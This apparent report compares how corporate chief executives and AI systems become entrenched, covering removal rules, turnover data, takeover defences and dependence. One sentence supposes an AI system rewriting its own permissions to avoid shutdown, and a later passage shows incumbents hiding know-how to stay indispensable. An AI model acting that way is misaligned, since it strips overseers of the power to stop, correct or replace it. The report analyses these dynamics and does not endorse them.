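# Passive and Active Entrenchment in Corporate Executives and AI Systems

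## What entrenchment means and how removal works

A chief executive is entrenched when they keep the job even though the company's owners would choose someone else if changing were free. The idea comes from corporate governance, the study of how owners keep control of the people who run their companies, and it also applies to an AI system that does a job for an organisation. In both settings, the incumbent is the executive or AI system now doing the job, and the principal is the party entitled to remove the incumbent. The principal is the shareholders and the board of directors they elect in the case of a company, and the organisation that deploys the system in the case of AI.

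Active entrenchment occurs when incumbents build or obtain barriers, such as a board of friends, in order to stay. Entrenchment is passive when other people have come to depend on an incumbent who never aimed to become entrenched. For example, a chief executive may be the only person the biggest customers trust. The terms "active" and "passive" are descriptive and do not appear to be an established pair in corporate governance research.

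### Who can remove a chief executive

Shareholders seldom dismiss a chief executive themselves. They elect directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Lyman's *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* describes replacement as a duty that shareholders delegate to the board. A board vote is normally enough to remove a chief executive, though contracts can slow the process. *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, a survey of 2025 by the executive-search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, reports that British boards can give notice at any time, whereas German chief executives serve fixed terms.

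Shareholders who want a change that the board resists can vote the directors out, or threaten to. Activist investors buy a stake in a company to press for changes, and they routinely make this threat. According to a Barclays count cited by Russell Reynolds Associates, 32 chief executives resigned within a year of an activist campaign in 2025, up from 27 in 2024 and 23 in 2023. Some of them would have left anyway, but the count doesn't measure how many.

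A takeover can remove a chief executive even if the board objects. A buyer who acquires a majority of the shares can replace the directors and then the chief executive. Takeover defences are legal devices that can stop a hostile purchase by making it slow or expensive.

Short of a takeover, directors normally decide whether to remove a chief executive, and their interests differ from the owners'. They may like the chief executive, and Lyman points out that dismissing someone they hired can reflect badly on them.

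### Who can remove an AI system

Removing an AI system can mean shutting it down, withdrawing its permissions (the accounts and tools through which it acts) while the software keeps running, or giving its job to another model or supplier. An executive who is removed no longer holds the post, whereas a model runs in many copies for many customers, so an organisation that drops it ends only its own use.

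Parties other than the deploying organisation can also force an AI system to be withdrawn. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore them until 1 July. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) uses the episode to argue that a means of stopping an AI system is as much an institution as a device. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Such rules rarely specify who may press the button, what evidence they need, or who is responsible if nobody presses it. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

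Company law leaves little doubt that a board may dismiss its chief executive, but it is uncertain whether the board will do so. With an AI system, even the authority to stop it may be unclear or divided. Perez adds that stopping the system at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

A stop button may halt an AI system in seconds, but someone still has to find a person or another system to do its work.

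### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Forced turnover occurs when a board dismisses a chief executive or pushes them out. Studies of North American listed companies mostly find a rate of 2 to 3 per cent a year. Remesal (2018), in *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, cites a figure of about 2 per cent from earlier work. Lyman counts 1,260 forced departures in 42,513 company-years up to 2019, or 3 per cent, with the rate peaking at roughly 4 per cent early in a chief executive's tenure.

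These counts rest on inference, because American companies must announce that a chief executive has left but need not give the reason. In August 2024, Starbucks announced that Laxman Narasimhan was "stepping down". The next day, it described his departure in a regulatory filing as a termination "without cause", according to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a report by exechange, a firm that researches executive departures. Academic researchers mostly classify departures using a procedure that Robert Parrino published in 1997. It uses press reports, the time between announcement and exit, and the executive's age, and it counts almost every departure after the age of 60 as voluntary.

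Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, gave up sorting. They asked how many departures would not have happened had the company done well. At the companies with the best share returns, they reason, hardly anybody leaves because of bad results, so the departure rate there measures retirement, illness and everything else unrelated to performance. They attribute any higher rate at weaker companies to the weaker performance:

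$$P_{\text{perf}}(x) = \frac{P_{\text{turn}}(x) - P_{\text{other}}}{1 - P_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{turn}}(x)$ is the yearly chance of a departure at performance level $x$, and $P_{\text{other}}$ is the chance among the top tenth of performers. The denominator corrects for executives who would have left that year anyway. They estimate the yearly chance of a departure at 18.7 per cent in the worst-performing tenth and 7.7 per cent in the best, so the formula gives 11.0 divided by 92.3, or about 12 per cent, for the worst tenth. Averaged over all companies, performance-induced turnover is 4.4 per cent a year, or 38 per cent of all departures. Their alternative method, which allows for some performance-driven exits at successful companies, gives 6.4 per cent a year, or 55 per cent of departures. Parrino's procedure, applied to nearly the same data, gives 619 forced departures in 20,435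 years of service, or 3 per cent a year.

The 4.4 to 6.4 per cent figure is not the true dismissal rate, because it includes executives who chose to retire when results turned bad and leaves out those whom boards fired over a scandal. But Parrino's procedure clearly misses some departures linked to poor performance. The departures it labels voluntary rise from 6.8 per cent a year among the very best performers to 13.7 per cent among the very worst. Normal retirement does not explain this increase, since executives do not reach retirement age sooner at failing companies.

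Forced turnover falls from 4.6 per cent in the second year of tenure to 1.0 per cent from the seventeenth year on, which earlier writers took as a sign that executives become entrenched over time. Performance-induced turnover falls only from 7.0 to 5.3 per cent. Jenter and Lewellen conclude that much of the apparent entrenchment is an artefact of assuming that older executives leave by choice.

Remesal also did not classify departures in advance, but put performance-related dismissals at only 1.2 per cent a year, the lowest of the estimates. Remesal's model assumes that investors set pay and dismissals jointly and fire executives only after a run of poor results, while a separate process unrelated to performance accounts for all other exits. Jenter and Lewellen instead attribute to performance any turnover that varies with it. Most of the gap between 1.2 and 6.4 per cent probably comes from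 these different assumptions, so better press reports on why executives left would not close it.

Figures for the last two years suggest that boards have become more willing to dismiss executives. exechange scores departures from the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest listed American companies, on nine signs of pressure, such as short notice or a missing succession plan, and counts a departure as forced if it scores eight or more. By this measure, 39.8 per cent of departures in 2025 were forced, after a record 41.6 per cent in 2024 and a low of 18.7 per cent in 2017. The 134 forced exits in 2024 amount to only about 4.5 per cent of the companies in the index, and the average over the nine years from 2017 is a little over 3 per cent, close to the academic figure. One of the nine signs is a falling share price, so the scores cannot be used to test whether boards punish poor performance.

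Other recent counts include departures of every kind, not only dismissals. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) records 168 new chief executives in that index in 2025, the most since 2010. Russell Reynolds Associates counted 234 departures across the large stock indices it follows worldwide, also a record. *CEO turnover hit record high in 2025* (2026), in the trade publication HRD, reports that 32 per cent of these were planned successions and 26 per cent were retirements. Departures then fell. O’Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* gives 101 for the first half of 2026, the lowest first half in nine years of tracking.

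The gap in chief executive turnover between the worst-performing S&P 500 companies and the rest narrowed in 2025, which seems to conflict with the picture of stricter boards but may have another explanation. Compared with the year before, turnover fell from 18 to 14 per cent among the worst-performing quarter and rose from 7 to 12 per cent among the rest, according to a summary of Conference Board research in OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025). By Jenter and Lewellen's logic, a gap that shrinks from eleven points to two means that fewer executives left because of bad results. But the worst quarter is only 125 companies, so the fall there is about five people. Most of the change came from the other companies, where about nineteen more chief executives left. A rise in planned handovers there would narrow the gap even if no more poor performers kept their jobs.

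### When replacement is worth its price

A low dismissal rate does not show that anyone is entrenched, because most chief executives may be good at the job. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the principal weighs when deciding whether to dismiss an executive.

Replacement cost is everything lost by changing incumbents, apart from any difference in how well the old and the new one perform. For a chief executive it includes severance pay, the search firm's fee and the knowledge that leaves with the person; for an AI system, the labour of connecting and testing another one and retraining the staff who use it. A principal that follows its own interest replaces the incumbent when the gain from the alternative exceeds the replacement cost. If the incumbent yields $i$ a year, the rival $r$, the principal looks $T$ years ahead and the replacement cost is $C$, the rule is to replace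 when

$$T\,(r - i) > C.$$

Suppose the incumbent yields 100 a year and the rival would yield 108, over five years with no discounting. Switching to the rival would gain the principal 5 × 8 = 40 before replacement costs. If replacement costs 30, the principal replaces the incumbent and ends up 10 better off. If it costs 60, switching would lose the principal 20, so the incumbent stays even though it is the worse candidate and did nothing to keep its position.

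In the same example, replacing the incumbent at a cost of 60 is worthwhile only if a rival would yield more than 112 a year, so the incumbent can be as much as 12 a year worse than the best alternative and keep the job. This protection also depends on how far ahead the principal looks. Over ten years, the gain from the original rival would be 80, which exceeds the cost, so the principal would replace the incumbent.

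If the best available rival instead yields only 97, replacement would lose the principal 15 over five years even at zero cost. The incumbent stays because it is the best option, so it is not entrenched. The two situations look identical from outside because the incumbent stays in both, but only an entrenched incumbent would be replaced if replacement cost nothing.

Nobody can run that test on a real company, and the rival's yield is always an estimate. The incumbent's quality is uncertain too. Lyman estimates that about 40 per cent of a board's initial uncertainty about its chief executive remains after fifteen years. A board may not know whether it faces the rival worth 97 or the one worth 108. Economists therefore work backwards from how boards behave. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) found that the average board acts as if a dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million.

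### The narrow and the wide sense of the word

Many economists would not call the incumbent in the example entrenched, because they use the word for retention against the owners' interest. Lyman defines entrenchment as a set of inefficient mechanisms that protect chief executives from losing their jobs. Taylor's model uses the same idea and splits the cost of a dismissal in two. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, one part is direct costs such as severance, and the other is intangible costs that directors feel and shareholders do not, such as losing a friendship. Only the directors' private cost counts as entrenchment.

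Suppose again that the replacement cost is 60, but that shareholders bear only 20 of it and the other 40 is the directors' own discomfort. Shareholders would want the change because they would gain 40 and bear only 20. The board refuses because it weighs the full 60 against that gain. This is entrenchment in the narrow sense, even if the chief executive did nothing to cause it. If shareholders bear the whole 60, the board serves them well by keeping the incumbent, and there is no entrenchment in the narrow sense.

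The wide sense covers any case in which an incumbent is kept only because replacement is costly or difficult, so it includes both versions. Unlike the narrow sense, it does not single out cases in which a board has failed the firm's owners. Remesal has good reason to separate weak governance from genuine obstacles to replacement, such as a shortage of suitable successors or knowledge specific to the firm, because better governance would not remove those obstacles. The wide sense is still better suited to comparing executives with AI systems, so this report uses it from here on.

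One reason is that a cost that is real on the day of the decision may have been avoidable earlier. Suppose that spending 10 on training a deputy some years before would have cut the replacement cost from 60 to 25. The owners could then have replaced the incumbent and come out 5 ahead after paying for the training. Without the deputy, they are right to keep the incumbent, but they are poorer than they needed to be. An analyst who starts from the day of the decision and looks only for disloyal directors will find nothing wrong.

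The other reason is that the people who pay for removal may not be the people whom retention harms. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to screen loan applications, and replacing it would cost the lender 60 and gain it 40. If the system's errors also cost applicants 10 a year, a better system would bring 90 in total over five years, which is more than the 60 it costs. The lender would still keep the old system, and the applicants have no vote on the decision. This is not entrenchment in the narrow sense, because keeping the system serves the owners' interest.

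Describing an incumbent as entrenched in this sense does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Replacing an incumbent, whether a person or an AI system, always involves some expense or disruption, so some protection from removal is normal. The useful questions are how much protection the incumbent now has and who could have limited it.

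## Protection that executives build for themselves

Entrenchment is active when an incumbent seeks a barrier to removal in order to stay, and the barrier works through rules or votes, for example by raising the number of votes that a removal takes. An executive who steers the company into investments that nobody else could manage is not actively entrenched by this definition, because the protection comes from the company's dependence on the executive. An AI system that rewrote its own permissions to avoid a shutdown would meet both conditions.

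It is much harder to establish why a company has a protective provision than to establish that it has one. Anyone can read a company's charter and bylaws, but they seldom record who wanted a provision or why. The main studies therefore count barriers and don't examine motives. They are better evidence of how protected executives are than of what those executives did to get the protection.

### How each device blocks removal

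A friendly board protects a chief executive from dismissal by the directors. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) points out that chief executives at least approve the list of candidates for the board, and that shareholders almost always elect that list. American stock exchanges reduced executives' direct say over nominations after 2002 but did not end their influence. The paper calls directors "co-opted" if they joined after the chief executive took office, on the theory that they feel some loyalty to someone who helped appoint them.

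Shareholders who dislike the board can vote the directors out, but a staggered board slows them down. The directors serve in classes, almost always three, and only one class stands for election each year. On a board of nine, challengers who win every contested seat hold three seats after the first annual meeting and don't gain a majority until the second.

A poison pill blocks a takeover. The company issues rights to its shareholders, and if a buyer's stake passes a threshold, every shareholder except the buyer can typically buy new shares at a steep discount. This shrinks the buyer's stake and makes the purchase prohibitively expensive. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, put the usual threshold at 10 to 15 per cent. The board can cancel the pill, so a determined bidder will try to replace the board first. If the board is also staggered, that takes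 two annual meetings.

Supermajority rules require more than a simple majority of votes to change the bylaws, change the charter or approve a merger. In a case where a bylaw change required two-thirds of all outstanding shares, a Delaware court concluded that outside shareholders had practically no chance of removing defences that management had written into the bylaws. If insiders own 10 per cent of the shares and the holders of another 20 per cent never vote, challengers need about 67 of the remaining 70 per cent. Managers with a large block of shares can also use the rules on mergers and charter changes to obstruct a buyer, even after losing control of the board.

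Golden parachutes are payments to executives who lose their jobs or are demoted after a change of control. They do not prevent removal and only add to the buyer's costs. They may even make removal easier, because an executive who will be paid on leaving has less reason to fight a bid. Bebchuk and colleagues count golden parachutes as entrenchment because their definition covers protection from removal or from its consequences. If entrenchment means only keeping the job, it is doubtful that golden parachutes count.

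Shares with extra votes can block every channel that depends on a shareholder vote. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 10 carries ten votes while the rest carry one each. The founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90 in total, so the founder chooses the directors and no bidder can outvote them. Facebook, LinkedIn and Groupon all went public with share structures like this (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014, *Governance and CEO Turnover*). Bebchuk and colleagues left such companies out of their study because the extra votes may make the other defences relatively unimportant.

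### Whether protection lowers a company's value

Bebchuk and colleagues measured protection with an entrenchment index. They started from 24 provisions that a research service tracked for investors and kept the six that shareholders regularly opposed: staggered boards, poison pills, golden parachutes and three supermajority rules. In 2003 and 2004, shareholders passed 91 per cent of resolutions against staggered boards, 72 per cent of those against poison pills, 62 per cent of those against golden parachutes, and all of those against supermajority rules, though such resolutions do not bind the board. A company gets one point for each provision it has, so its score runs from zero to six. About half the companies scored three or more.

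They then compared the scores with Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. The data cover 1,400 to 1,800 American companies at a time, and the main regressions run from 1992 to 2002. The controls include size, age, profitability, industry and the other 18 provisions. Each extra point on the index was associated with a fall of 0.044 in the logarithm of industry-adjusted Q, or roughly 4 per cent. The other 18 provisions, taken together, were not associated with lower value.

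Cheap companies attract bidders, which gives their managers more reason to adopt defences, so low value could cause the protection instead of resulting from it. To check this, Bebchuk and colleagues followed the same companies over time and found that value fell as companies added provisions. They also compared scores in 1990 with value in 1998 to 2002, and the link held even after they allowed for value in 1990. So companies that were weak from the start can't account for the whole link. But worsening management could still cause both new defences and falling value, and the researchers say their evidence does not establish the direction of causation.

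A low score doesn't always mean an executive is easy to remove. Of the 15 companies worth more than $100 billion in 2002, only one scored above three. Nobody had ever launched a hostile bid or a contested board election at a company that large, so their managers didn't need the defences.

Cremers, Masconale and Sepe, in *Commitment And Entrenchment In Corporate Governance*, dispute that all six provisions do harm. They used data from 1978 to 2008 and separated the provisions that directors can adopt alone from those that need shareholders' approval. The table's figures on how common each provision was come from Bebchuk and colleagues, and its last two columns follow Cremers and colleagues.

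| Provision | Companies that had it, 1990–2002 | Who can adopt it | Link with company value, 1978–2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staggered board | about 60% throughout | Board, with shareholders' approval | Higher |
| Supermajority for mergers | 39%, falling to 32% | Board, with shareholders' approval | Higher |
| Supermajority for charter changes | about 3% throughout | Board, with shareholders' approval | Higher |
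| Poison pill | 54% to 59% | Board alone | Lower |
| Golden parachute | 53%, rising to 70% | Board alone | Lower |
| Limits on bylaw changes | 14.5%, rising to 23% | Board alone | Lower |

*What Matters in Governance?* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains the pattern. After a disappointing year, shareholders cannot tell whether the managers have failed or have started a project that will pay off later, so they can't credibly promise to leave the managers alone. Managers therefore favour projects with quick results, and employees and suppliers hesitate to invest in a company whose plans may change with its next directors. A staggered board makes the promise credible because it takes away the shareholders' power to act immediately. Consistent with this, Cremers and colleagues find that shareholder-approved protections are worth more at companies with more long-term innovation, and at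 companies where commitments by employees and customers are likely to matter more.

The two teams agree about pills, golden parachutes and limits on bylaw changes. They disagree about the other three provisions, which Bebchuk and colleagues also associated with lower company value over a shorter period. Neither result establishes causation. Shareholders may be more willing to approve protection for managers they already trust, and those companies would have done well anyway.

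Shareholders could have wanted staggered boards when they approved them, as the commitment argument claims, and still have voted against them later. A commitment is useful only if the people it binds would sometimes like to escape it. The 91 per cent success rate of resolutions against staggered boards shows that shareholders wanted to be free of them in 2003 and 2004, but not that approving them earlier was a mistake.

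### Whether protected executives survive poor results

Company value is only indirect evidence of entrenchment. Coles and colleagues studied forced departures of chief executives from S&P 1500 companies between 1996 and 2010. On average, 47 per cent of directors were co-opted, meaning they had joined the board after the chief executive took office. The study estimated how strongly a poor annual share return, relative to the market, raises the chance of a forced departure, and whether that effect weakens as the proportion of co-opted directors rises.

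On a board with average co-option, the sensitivity was −1.331, so a return ten percentage points lower made a forced departure about 13 per cent more likely. On a board one standard deviation above the average, the sensitivity was −0.476, and the same difference in returns made a forced departure only about 5 per cent more likely. On a wholly co-opted board, the sensitivity was −0.092, so returns made almost no difference.

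The proportion of directors who were formally independent of management made no significant difference. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were associated with weaker monitoring, much like other co-opted directors, while those who were already on the board were associated with stronger monitoring. This is a little surprising because most of the earlier directors had helped hire the chief executive, and Lyman points out that dismissing someone they hired can reflect badly on directors. Loyalty to the executive seems to matter more than embarrassment about having made a bad hire.

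These results have some important limits:

- Coles and colleagues count every departure before the age of 60 as forced and every later one as voluntary, which is cruder than Parrino's procedure.
- Their method drops every company that had no forced departure in the period, which leaves 2,152 company-years out of nearly 19,000.
- A weaker response to bad results is not the same as fewer dismissals. In the same regressions, more co-option went with *more* forced departures at average returns. Part of this is probably mechanical, because the co-opted share of a board climbs during an executive's tenure and drops to zero when a successor arrives, so departures tend to fall in years when it is high.

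Later work suggests that entrenchment does protect executives from dismissal. The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* cites a 2019 study in which co-opted directors made dismissal less likely. *Excessive managerial entrenchment, corporate governance, and firm performance* (Antounian, Dah and Harakeh, 2021) used the six-provision index and found that companies with excess entrenchment were less likely to replace their chief executive after poor performance. Those companies also paid their executives more and had lower value.

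The link between takeover defences and dismissals of all kinds is less consistent. Fisman and colleagues studied 1,304 dismissals at S&P 1500 companies from 1994 to 2007, measuring defences mainly by a count of all 24 provisions. Among executives with five years or less in the job, each extra provision was associated with about 6 per cent lower odds of dismissal, or 4 per cent lower after adjusting for year and industry. Among longer-serving executives there was no reliable effect, and on the six-provision index more protection was associated with more dismissals.

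Fisman and colleagues also question whether boards *should* respond strongly to poor results. Share returns reflect luck as well as skill, and shareholders may blame an executive for bad luck. In their model, directors bear a cost $C$ if they act against the chief executive and a cost $S$ if they act against the shareholders' wishes. A replacement has expected quality $\bar q$. The board dismisses an incumbent of quality $q$ when

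$$q < \bar q - C + S \quad \text{if shareholders want a dismissal,}$$
$$q < \bar q - C - S \quad \text{if they do not.}$$

Suppose $\bar q$ is 100, $C$ is 5 and $S$ is 3. The board dismisses anyone below 98 if shareholders demand it, but only those below 92 if shareholders are content. An executive worth 97 who has a bad year loses the job, while one worth 93 who has a very good year keeps it. If the directors could ignore the shareholders, $S$ would be zero and the cut-off would be 95, so the board would keep the executive worth 97 and dismiss the one worth 93.

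Takeover defences lower $S$, and co-opted directors raise $C$. Both make a chief executive harder to remove, but only a lower $S$ can improve the board's choices. Fisman and colleagues found that return on assets changed more favourably in the year before a dismissal at companies with more defences. The change was 0.27 percentage points better with an increase in defences of one standard deviation, or 2.7 provisions. This fits the idea that well-defended boards fire fewer executives for bad luck. If the defences mainly sheltered bad executives, performance before a dismissal should have been especially bad at well-defended companies.

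Fisman and colleagues have weaker evidence on the executives whom boards kept. Measured by the 24-provision count, defences made no notable difference overall. They were associated with better later results only among executives whose records put them most at risk of dismissal, and that finding is statistically fragile. Measured by the six-provision index, retained executives at better-defended companies did worse overall. Fisman and colleagues accept the evidence that defences are usually not good for companies.

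This makes the findings on co-opted boards harder to interpret, since a board that overlooks one bad year may be showing good judgement. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* argues that such boards promote innovation because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. But Coles and colleagues also found that chief executives are paid more when more of the board is co-opted, though their pay is not tied more closely to performance. The board's capture by its chief executive would explain this finding, but patience with bad luck would not.

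### A board that is lenient on purpose

Owners may also want a board that is somewhat loyal to the chief executive. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, give a theoretical argument for this, without company data. In their model, a chief executive who finds they can't solve a problem alone can ask the board for help. Helping distracts the directors from their other duties, which destroys the value of the solution with probability $\eta$. Asking also reveals that the executive was stuck, and a fully independent board would respond by hiring someone else. An executive who expects this may keep quiet, leaving the problem unsolved.

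Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and $\eta$ is 0.3, so the board's help is worth 0.7. In the version of the model without AI, an executive who got stuck has a one-in-three chance of solving the next problem alone, compared with one in two for a new recruit. Both would ask the board for help next time if they needed it, because the model ends there and they have no job left to protect. Replacing the stuck executive therefore gains the company only

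$$\eta\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.05.$$

The owners lose little by keeping this executive and gain a lot from hearing about the problem. So they choose a board that will sometimes keep a chief executive even when a better replacement is available.

AI strengthens this effect in the model. An executive with a private AI adviser has another source of advice and is less inclined to ask the directors. The owners respond by making the board even friendlier, which entrenches the executive further.

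A lenient board of this kind passes the test of means, since it changes how directors vote. Whether it passes the test of purpose depends on who wanted it. If the owners chose it for their own benefit, the entrenchment is not active, even though the executive welcomes it. In practice it is hard to tell who wanted the lenient board, because executives have their own reasons to want friendly directors.

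### A poison pill from before the executive's time

Suppose a board adopts a poison pill, and two years later the company hires a new chief executive from outside. A bidder then tries to take over the company and replace its management, but the pill defeats the bid. The new executive has inherited this protection, keeping the job because of a rule they did nothing to obtain. This isn't active entrenchment, because the pill passes the test of means but fails the test of purpose. It isn't passive entrenchment either, because nobody has come to depend on the newcomer.

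Inherited protection is probably common. In Bebchuk and colleagues' data, companies rarely changed their staggered boards, and a company with a high index score in 1990 was likely to have one in 2002. In Coles and colleagues' sample, the median chief executive had been in office for six years. Many executives at high-scoring companies must have inherited their defences. The link between the index and company value is therefore weak evidence of what the executives in office had done to protect themselves.

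An executive can also gain friendly directors without trying to. After the exchange rules changed in 2002, companies without a majority of independent directors had to appoint more of them, which raised co-option whether or not the chief executive wanted it. Coles and colleagues used this change to test whether co-option weakens monitoring, and their results largely held. If they are right, a chief executive can gain protection from directors whom the rules required the company to appoint.

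An executive's later conduct can turn inherited protection into active entrenchment. Suppose shareholders pass a resolution against the old pill and the chief executive persuades the directors to keep it. The executive has now sought the protection in order to stay. This may take little effort, since keeping an existing pill needs no shareholder vote and attracts less criticism than adopting a new one. An executive who says nothing about the pill is a harder case. If silence counted as purpose, nearly every executive at a company with takeover defenses would be actively entrenched, and the test would no longer separate active from passive entrenchment.

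The age of a pill has limited importance because a board can adopt one after a hostile bid arrives. Companies without a pill therefore still have what Bebchuk and colleagues, following earlier work, call a "shadow pill". An existing pill adds some protection, since it saves directors from having to adopt one during a takeover fight and stops a buyer from quickly building up a large stake on the open market. Either way, the bid fails only if the directors are willing to hold out. An executive who inherited a pill and then filled the board with allies personally built that part of the protection.

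## Dependence that makes an executive hard to replace

A chief executive can be hard to replace even at a company with no poison pill, yearly elections for every director and no friends of the executive on the board. The company may depend on what the executive knows, such as why a crucial contract has the terms it has. This entrenchment is passive even if the executive knows about the dependence and enjoys it, but it is no longer purely passive once the executive cultivates the dependence in order to stay.

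Companies also depend on executives who are very good at the job, which isn't entrenchment. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether a capable successor would gain the same advantage after enough years in the post. A successor might never develop a rare talent for judging acquisitions, so that talent counts as performance. Anyone who stays ten years gets to know the main customers, so losing that familiarity counts towards the replacement cost.

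### How the dependence builds up

Chief executives know things that no document records, such as what a supplier promised in conversation, or why the company abandoned a product that now looks attractive. In Lyman's data, chief executives had an average of about nine years' experience of the company when they took the job, and the average spell in the post lasted about eight years. A successor from outside starts without this knowledge and experience, which leads to mistakes and delays. This dependence can develop without anyone hiding information, because writing everything down takes time and colleagues have little reason to learn what they can ask the executive.

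Customers and lenders often trust a person more than a company. A company might owe $200 million to a bank whose managers have worked with its chief executive for a decade. If the bank would charge half a percentage point more under a new chief executive, replacing the current one would cost the company $1 million a year in extra interest until the successor earned the same trust. A Knowledge at Wharton summary of Taylor's research includes the time a new team needs to build relationships inside and outside the company among the real costs of a dismissal.

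A company may also have nobody ready to take over. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, traced what happened after chief executives of listed American companies died suddenly. About a third of the companies named a permanent successor within a week, always from inside the company, but 22 per cent took more than six months and 9 per cent took more than a year. An executive who is busy with customers may never find time to train a deputy, and the directors may not insist on it while business is good.

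The people around a chief executive adapt too. Managers learn which figures the executive wants to see and which risks the executive will accept, and they hire and organise accordingly. Some of that knowledge becomes useless under a successor with different preferences. According to Knowledge at Wharton, much of the senior management may leave when a new chief executive arrives, even if the board wanted to replace only one person. Colleagues may also openly resist a dismissal. In November 2023, most of the staff of the AI company OpenAI threatened to leave after the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

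Together, these costs can keep an executive in place even when none is large enough to do so alone. Suppose, as before, that a switch would gain the owners 40 over five years. If lost knowledge costs 12, strained relationships 20, the search for a successor 8 and the colleagues' readjustment 10, the total of 50 exceeds the gain, so the owners keep the incumbent.

### Why a successor can cost more to motivate

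Casamatta and Guembel (2004), in *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment*, describe a replacement cost that would remain even if the successor were as capable as the incumbent and had nothing to learn. In their model, a manager chooses a long-term strategy and carries it out over two periods. Able managers choose good strategies and weak managers choose bad ones, but at first nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. A bad strategy always produces poor results, while a good one sometimes produces strong results, more often if the manager works hard.

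Suppose the first period goes badly. An incumbent who stays and then succeeds proves that the strategy was good, and therefore that they are able, which should raise their future pay elsewhere. A newcomer who succeeds with the same strategy proves only that the predecessor chose well. The company has to make up for the missing reward to reputation with a larger bonus for success:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{c}{p\,\Delta a}, \qquad w_{\text{old}} = \max\left[0,\ \frac{c}{p\,\Delta a} - g\right]$$

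Here $c$ is the cost of hard work to the manager, $p$ is the chance that the strategy is good despite the poor start, $\Delta a$ is how much hard work raises a good strategy's chance of success, and $g$ is the value to the incumbent of the reputation that a success would bring.

If $c$ is 1, $p$ is 1/3 and hard work raises a good strategy's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75, the newcomer needs a bonus of 6 to work hard. If $g$ is 4, the incumbent will do the same work for a bonus of 2. Each succeeds one time in four when working hard, so the company expects to pay 1.5 to the newcomer or 0.5 to the incumbent, and it saves money by keeping the incumbent despite the poor results the incumbent has just produced.

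This weakens discipline from the start. Owners want managers to believe that poor results lead to dismissal, but everyone can foresee that keeping the manager will be cheaper once poor results arrive. The incumbent doesn't need to plan this protection. Making decisions with long-lasting effects is part of the job, and the protection comes from how outsiders assign credit and blame. Casamatta and Guembel cite Mike Parton, chief executive of Marconi, who was asked how much blame he accepted for the company's troubles and pointed out that he had not been on the board when it made the key strategic decisions.

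The effect should be strongest while an old decision still drives results, and fade as the successor makes their own decisions. Casamatta and Guembel do not estimate its size. They cite research showing that young companies and technology companies more often reset their executives' share options after the share price falls, which gives managers who stay a new incentive. That fits the theory, but these companies also have volatile shares, so their executives would more often hold worthless options anyway.

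### Whether the powerful party must intend anything

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a general account of power through dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He set the power of A over B equal to the dependence of B on A:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. Under this definition, A can have power without using it, wanting it or knowing about it. If a board wants a new chief executive but cannot find anyone else whom customers trust, the incumbent has power over the board, even if the incumbent has never thought about it.

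Executives also depend on their companies. Knowledge at Wharton reports that when dismissed chief executives go on to run another company, it is 90 per cent smaller than the one they left. A board can use this dependence to influence how an executive behaves, but it doesn't make the executive easier to replace.

The French sociologist Michel Crozier found a case in which intention mattered more. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), he studied the factories of France's state tobacco monopoly, where rules governed almost everything and machine breakdowns were the main exception. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. Production workers lost out when a machine stopped, and supervisors did not understand the repairs well enough to direct them. This gave the maintenance workers far more influence than their formal rank, although they had designed neither the machines nor the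 rules.

The dependence began without a plan, but it lasted partly because the maintenance workers deliberately preserved it. They explained nothing to the machine operators, objected if an operator tried to fix her own machine, and made sure that blueprints and maintenance instructions disappeared from the factories. Their jobs were secure anyway, so they were protecting their independence at work rather than their employment. An executive who might lose the job has an even stronger reason not to write down how the work is done.

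The political scientist Charles Lindblom described a form of influence that needs no such effort. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), he argued that governments hesitate to burden business because they depend on it for jobs and investment. If a new tax or regulation makes investments unprofitable, companies cancel them, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Each company only has to look after its own profits for this to happen, without lobbying, conspiring or wishing to punish anyone. Officials who foresee the result may drop the measure before they propose it.

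Like Lindblom's officials, a board may never propose dismissing a chief executive if its directors expect two large customers to leave as a result, even though neither the executive nor the customers have threatened anything. Passive entrenchment is therefore hard to observe, because a dismissal that nobody proposed leaves no record. The mechanism still requires somebody to be pursuing an interest, but that can be the customers alone.

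So dependence can protect an incumbent who never intended it. Crozier's factories are a reason to doubt that it will stay unintentional when the incumbent cares about the outcome.

### What a dismissal seems to cost

In Taylor's model of dismissals, a board gradually learns how able its chief executive is from profits and other signs, such as changes in market share. Each year it compares the incumbent with a replacement of unknown ability. The model predicts that boards would dismiss 13 per cent of chief executives a year if they considered only the financial cost of a change. Real boards dismissed about 2 per cent, so they behaved as if the cost were much higher.

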